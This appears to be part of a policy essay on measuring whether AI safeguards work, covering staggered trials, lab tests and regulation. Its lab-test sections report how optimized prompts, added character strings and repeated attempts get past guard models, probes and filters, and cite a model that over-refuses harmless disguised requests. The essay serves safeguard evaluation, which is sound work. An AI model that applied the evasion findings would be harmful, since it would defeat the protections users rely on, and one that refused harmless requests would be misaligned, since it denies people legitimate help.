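### One staggered release from start to finish

Suppose a company has a new filter against sexual pictures of real people for its image generator, and can release it in 30 regions. The company first chooses as its outcome the number of people who report to the police, a school or a helpline that someone has made such a picture of them, since blocked requests would only be a proxy for harm. It counts each victim in the region where they live, because people who make these pictures of classmates and coworkers usually live nearby. It leaves out pictures of celebrities, whose makers may live anywhere.

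The company draws lots to divide the regions into three groups of ten. Before the release starts, it publishes the groups, the schedule and the analysis method. It also agrees not to change its reporting form during the trial, and to announce the filter everywhere at once so that publicity doesn't raise reporting in some regions more than others.

The invented results show the number of victims reported in each quarter:

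| Regions | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 200 | 192 (filter) | 240 (filter) | 240 (filter) |
| Second ten | 200 | 240 | 240 (filter) | 240 (filter) |
| Last ten | 200 | 240 | 300 | 240 (filter) |

Regions with the filter had 20% fewer victims than those without it in both the second quarter (192 against 240) and the third (240 against 300), and reports in the last ten regions fell by 20% when those regions got the filter. A before-and-after comparison of the first ten regions would wrongly suggest that the filter had failed, because reports were rising everywhere and rose by 20% in those regions over the year.

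The company can combine all 12 counts in a regression that accounts for differences between the groups and for the nationwide trend. If reports are independent, the estimated reduction is 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 8% to 31%. A real analysis should also account for regions changing at different rates, which would widen the interval.

The last step is to look for displacement. The 20% already accounts for people who switched to a rival service, because victims were counted whatever tool had made the picture. To find out how many switched, the company needs to know which tool was used in each case. Suppose that without the filter, the first ten regions would have had 240 victims in the second quarter, 120 from the company's tool and 120 from its rivals' tools. The actual numbers were 40 and 152. The filter prevented 80 cases on the company's service, but 32 of them, or 40%, moved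 elsewhere.

If the company looked only at its own tool, it would report a reduction of two-thirds. That figure would be correct, but it would be more than three times the reduction in victims. Many victims won't know which tool someone used, so a regulator could also ask rival companies for weekly counts of sexual image requests from each region. If those requests jumped in regions that had just received the filter, that would be good evidence that people were switching to rival tools.

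### Comparing countries or tiers

When a company has already decided who gets a safeguard, researchers can compare countries, or paying users with free ones. Umbach and colleagues did this for Google's new warning, and X's paywall made a similar comparison possible for Grok. This method is useful when a law takes effect in only some countries, or when a company tries a feature on paying customers first.

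A country-by-country release gives weaker evidence than a release in random order because someone chose the countries for a reason. A company may start where the scandal was worst, just as cities put cameras where crime had risen. Researchers should therefore check that harm followed the same trend in the first countries and the others before the release, which requires months of earlier data. If no single country followed a similar trend, they can use a weighted average of several as the comparison, as the MrDeepfakes study did with subforums.

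### What laboratory tests can show

Laboratory tests provide the weakest evidence about harm because they have no real attackers or victims. But a company can run them before release, and they can rule out safeguards that don't work even under favorable conditions.

The August 2026 study *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a guard model and six other safeguards. Attacks on the undefended model succeeded 74% of the time, with a margin of error from 69% to 79%. Five of the six other safeguards left the success rate within that range. The sixth, which makes several altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote on the replies, reduced it to 65%.

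The same study shows how much the choice of attack matters. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests in three forms: as written, with a string of characters added that a computer had found to confuse models, and wrapped in fluent sentences optimized to get past each safeguard. These are the shares that three of the safeguards blocked:

| Safeguard | As written | With added characters | In fluent sentences |
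|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Filter that blocks improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A company that tested the probe only on plain requests would have thought it worked well. The filter for improbable text would have looked perfect against added characters but useless against everything else.

Companies often use several safeguards together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is:

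p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of harmful prompts. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of those prompts get past both, but if their failures have a correlation of 0.6, 6.4% do. A company that tested each safeguard separately and multiplied the results would expect less than a sixth of the real number. Combined safeguards can also refuse more harmless requests than separate tests suggest. In one study, separate tests predicted that seven safeguards together would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the combination refused 83%.

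That last figure is a reason to include harmless requests in every test. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, from September 2026, did so with requests disguised by swapping ordinary letters for similar-looking ones. Two of its four models refused these shares:

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
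| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Llama refused disguised harmless requests as often as disguised harmful ones, so it had stopped distinguishing between them. The results on harmful requests alone make it look slightly safer. In a separate run, it refused 83% of harmless requests that came with the attack's instructions but no disguise, so the instructions caused most of the problem.

A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss real progress. The researchers followed another model, Tülu 3, through three stages of training. Its refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could have been chance. Meanwhile, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 20 percentage points to 46. A company that looked only at the first figure would have concluded that the training achieved nothing. The four models are small and the main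 comparison used one disguise, so the exact numbers may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But adding harmless requests to a test takes little effort for any model.

### How many people a trial needs

In the United States, the suicide rate was 14.1 per 100,000 people in 2023, according to Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, and 13.7 in 2024, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall from 14 per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is about:

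n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk of death without the safeguard (0.00014) and p₂ is the risk with it (0.000126). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The trial would need about 10.6 million people in each group, followed for a year. The researchers would expect about 1,490 deaths in the group without the safeguard and 1,340 in the group with it. The difference of 150 is only 2.8 times the typical random variation, so a much smaller trial would probably miss it.

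An effect that small still matters. The United States had 48,824 suicides in 2024, according to CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics*, so a 10% reduction nationwide would save almost 4,900 lives a year.

A service with a million users would need more than 21 years to complete this trial. ChatGPT, with over a billion weekly users, could in principle complete it in one year by enrolling about 2% of them. The largest companies therefore have enough users, and their main obstacle is finding out which of them have died.

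Researchers can reduce the numbers by choosing a more common outcome or studying people at higher risk:

| Outcome and population | Risk without the measure | Fall to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.014% a year | 10% | 21 million in two groups |
| Suicide or attempt, general population | 0.215% a year | 11.6% | 1.2 million in two groups |
| Attempt, high-risk patients | About 4% in 18 months | 25% | 19,500 in three groups |

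The second row comes from *The PRINTEMPS study*, a French trial of a suicide prevention app, and the third from *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, an American trial. The trials used slightly different statistical standards, but most of the difference between the rows comes from the outcome, the population and the size of the effect. The American researchers chose 25% because health system managers told them a smaller benefit probably wouldn't persuade anyone to adopt the program. An AI company could likewise ask in advance what reduction would justify the cost of its safeguard.

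For a chatbot, the high-risk users could be those whose conversations show signs of crisis. The company would have to identify them with the same detector in both test groups, before the safeguard acts. If the safeguard changed what people said and therefore who got flagged, the flagged users in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a company sends 1,000 harmful requests to a filter and none gets through. The real failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). If the service gets a million similar requests a day, a 0.3% failure rate would let 3,000 of them through.

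The rule depends on future requests resembling the tested ones. That is a reasonable assumption for accidental harm, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to people who ask ordinary questions, but not for attackers, who look for requests the company didn't test.

The rule can badly underestimate a safeguard's failure rate. The filter for improbable text blocked all 100 requests with added characters, so its failure rate under the rule would be no more than about 3%, but its failure rate against fluent sentences was 100%. Even the guard model was less reliable than it first appeared. The first kind of optimized attack succeeded against it 3% of the time, but a second kind, in which another AI model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search effort.

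Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a program that makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It can then reuse the successful prompt until the company notices. For attacks, the time and skill needed to break a safeguard, which Clymer and colleagues measure, are therefore more informative than a failure rate.

### Is it wrong to withhold a safeguard?

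The main ethical objection to these trials is that some people go without protection so that researchers can learn something. If the safeguard works, a teenager in the comparison group might come to harm that it would have prevented. Participants also may not have agreed to the risk. CrimeSolutions notes that visitors in the decoy-site experiments didn't know they were in a study and hadn't consented.

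A staggered release doesn't have to delay protection. If a company would take three months to reach every region anyway, choosing the order at random leaves no more people waiting than choosing it for convenience. But if the company could protect everyone tomorrow, staggering the release only to create a comparison group would delay protection.

A second reply is to give everyone some protection and compare variants. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* tested three warnings against each other and against no warning, and a company could drop the no-warning group. This removes most of the objection, but the company would learn less, because two warnings that perform equally well may both be effective or both be useless.

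*The PRINTEMPS study* suggests another way to test a safeguard without withholding it from anyone. Its app was available to the whole population, and the trial varied only whether local authorities promoted it. OpenAI could test parental alerts the same way, by inviting a random group of parents to link their accounts while leaving the feature open to all. Suppose the invitation raises the share of teenagers with a linked parent from 10% to 30%, and self-harm visits to hospital fall from 1,000 to 980 per 100,000 teenagers. That is 20 fewer visits for 20,000 extra links, so the links prevented about one visit per 1,000 links. But because the invitation changes whether an account is linked for only a fifth of the teenagers, this trial would need about 25 times as many participants as one that compared linked accounts with unlinked ones directly.

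The objection also depends on the safeguard being helpful, which the trial is meant to test. A refusal may send someone in crisis to a worse chatbot, and an alert may reach an abusive parent. Releasing an untested safeguard to everyone exposes all users to these risks and leaves no comparison group for detecting them.

The objection to withholding a safeguard for a trial is decisive in some cases, such as switching off a filter against child abuse images for half of a service's users, or giving the public an unfiltered model that could help with biological weapons. It is also strong where good trials have already shown a benefit. But it is weak against randomizing the order of a release that will take months anyway, or comparing two plausible messages. For most safeguards between these extremes, a short delay seems justifiable if independent monitors can end the trial as soon as one group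 is clearly doing worse.

### What regulators could require

Existing laws require companies to report incidents and publish safety frameworks, but not to run trials. A regulator could start by requiring companies to register any test of a deployed safeguard before it begins. The registration would include the outcome to be measured, the comparison group, the number of users and the date of the analysis. AI researchers don't routinely register their studies in advance. According to *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, AI conferences don't require it, and the author checklist at NeurIPS, one of the largest, doesn't cover it.

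Medicine provides some evidence of what registration can do. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials publicly, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. A likely reason is that researchers could no longer choose their best outcome after seeing the results. However, the study had no comparison group, and ordinary heart treatment also improved over the period, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

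Registration alone doesn't make anyone publish. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The government could have fined the late sponsors but had fined none. Still, because the trials were on a public register, outsiders could count the missing results, which nobody can do for AI safeguards.

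An AI regulator could avoid the same problem by making publication a condition of something the company wants. For example, it could bar a company from citing a safeguard in its safety framework until the company had published every registered test of that safeguard. Bland proposes that the register now being built for AI in British policing should include negative and inconclusive findings, the exact version tested, and any changes during the trial. He would require less for an assistant that answers staff questions about HR policy than for facial recognition, and a regulator could similarly reserve the strictest rules for safeguards against serious harm.

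Regulators could also set a stricter standard of proof. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A company that ran 20 tests of a useless safeguard would then have about a 5% chance of finding at least one significant benefit, instead of 40%. Each trial would need to be about 70% larger. The recommendation is for studies of how AI affects people's performance, and according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines improves research.

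Someone other than the company should analyze the results. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which independent researchers reanalyzed published data. They reached the same broad conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of their estimates closely matched the original. Even a company's honest estimate could therefore change considerably if someone else analyzed the same data. The regulator should choose the analysts, because a company that hires them can decline to rehire them.

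Those analysts will need data that a company can't publish, such as conversations about suicide. The analysts could work inside a secure system that lets them take out only group totals, and the regulator could require the company to keep the relevant logs until they finish. Tests that would generate child abuse images need a separate legal route, since they are illegal for developers. Kale and colleagues point out that law enforcement can run them but may lack the money or expertise. They recommend that governments let vetted institutions run these tests under secure conditions.
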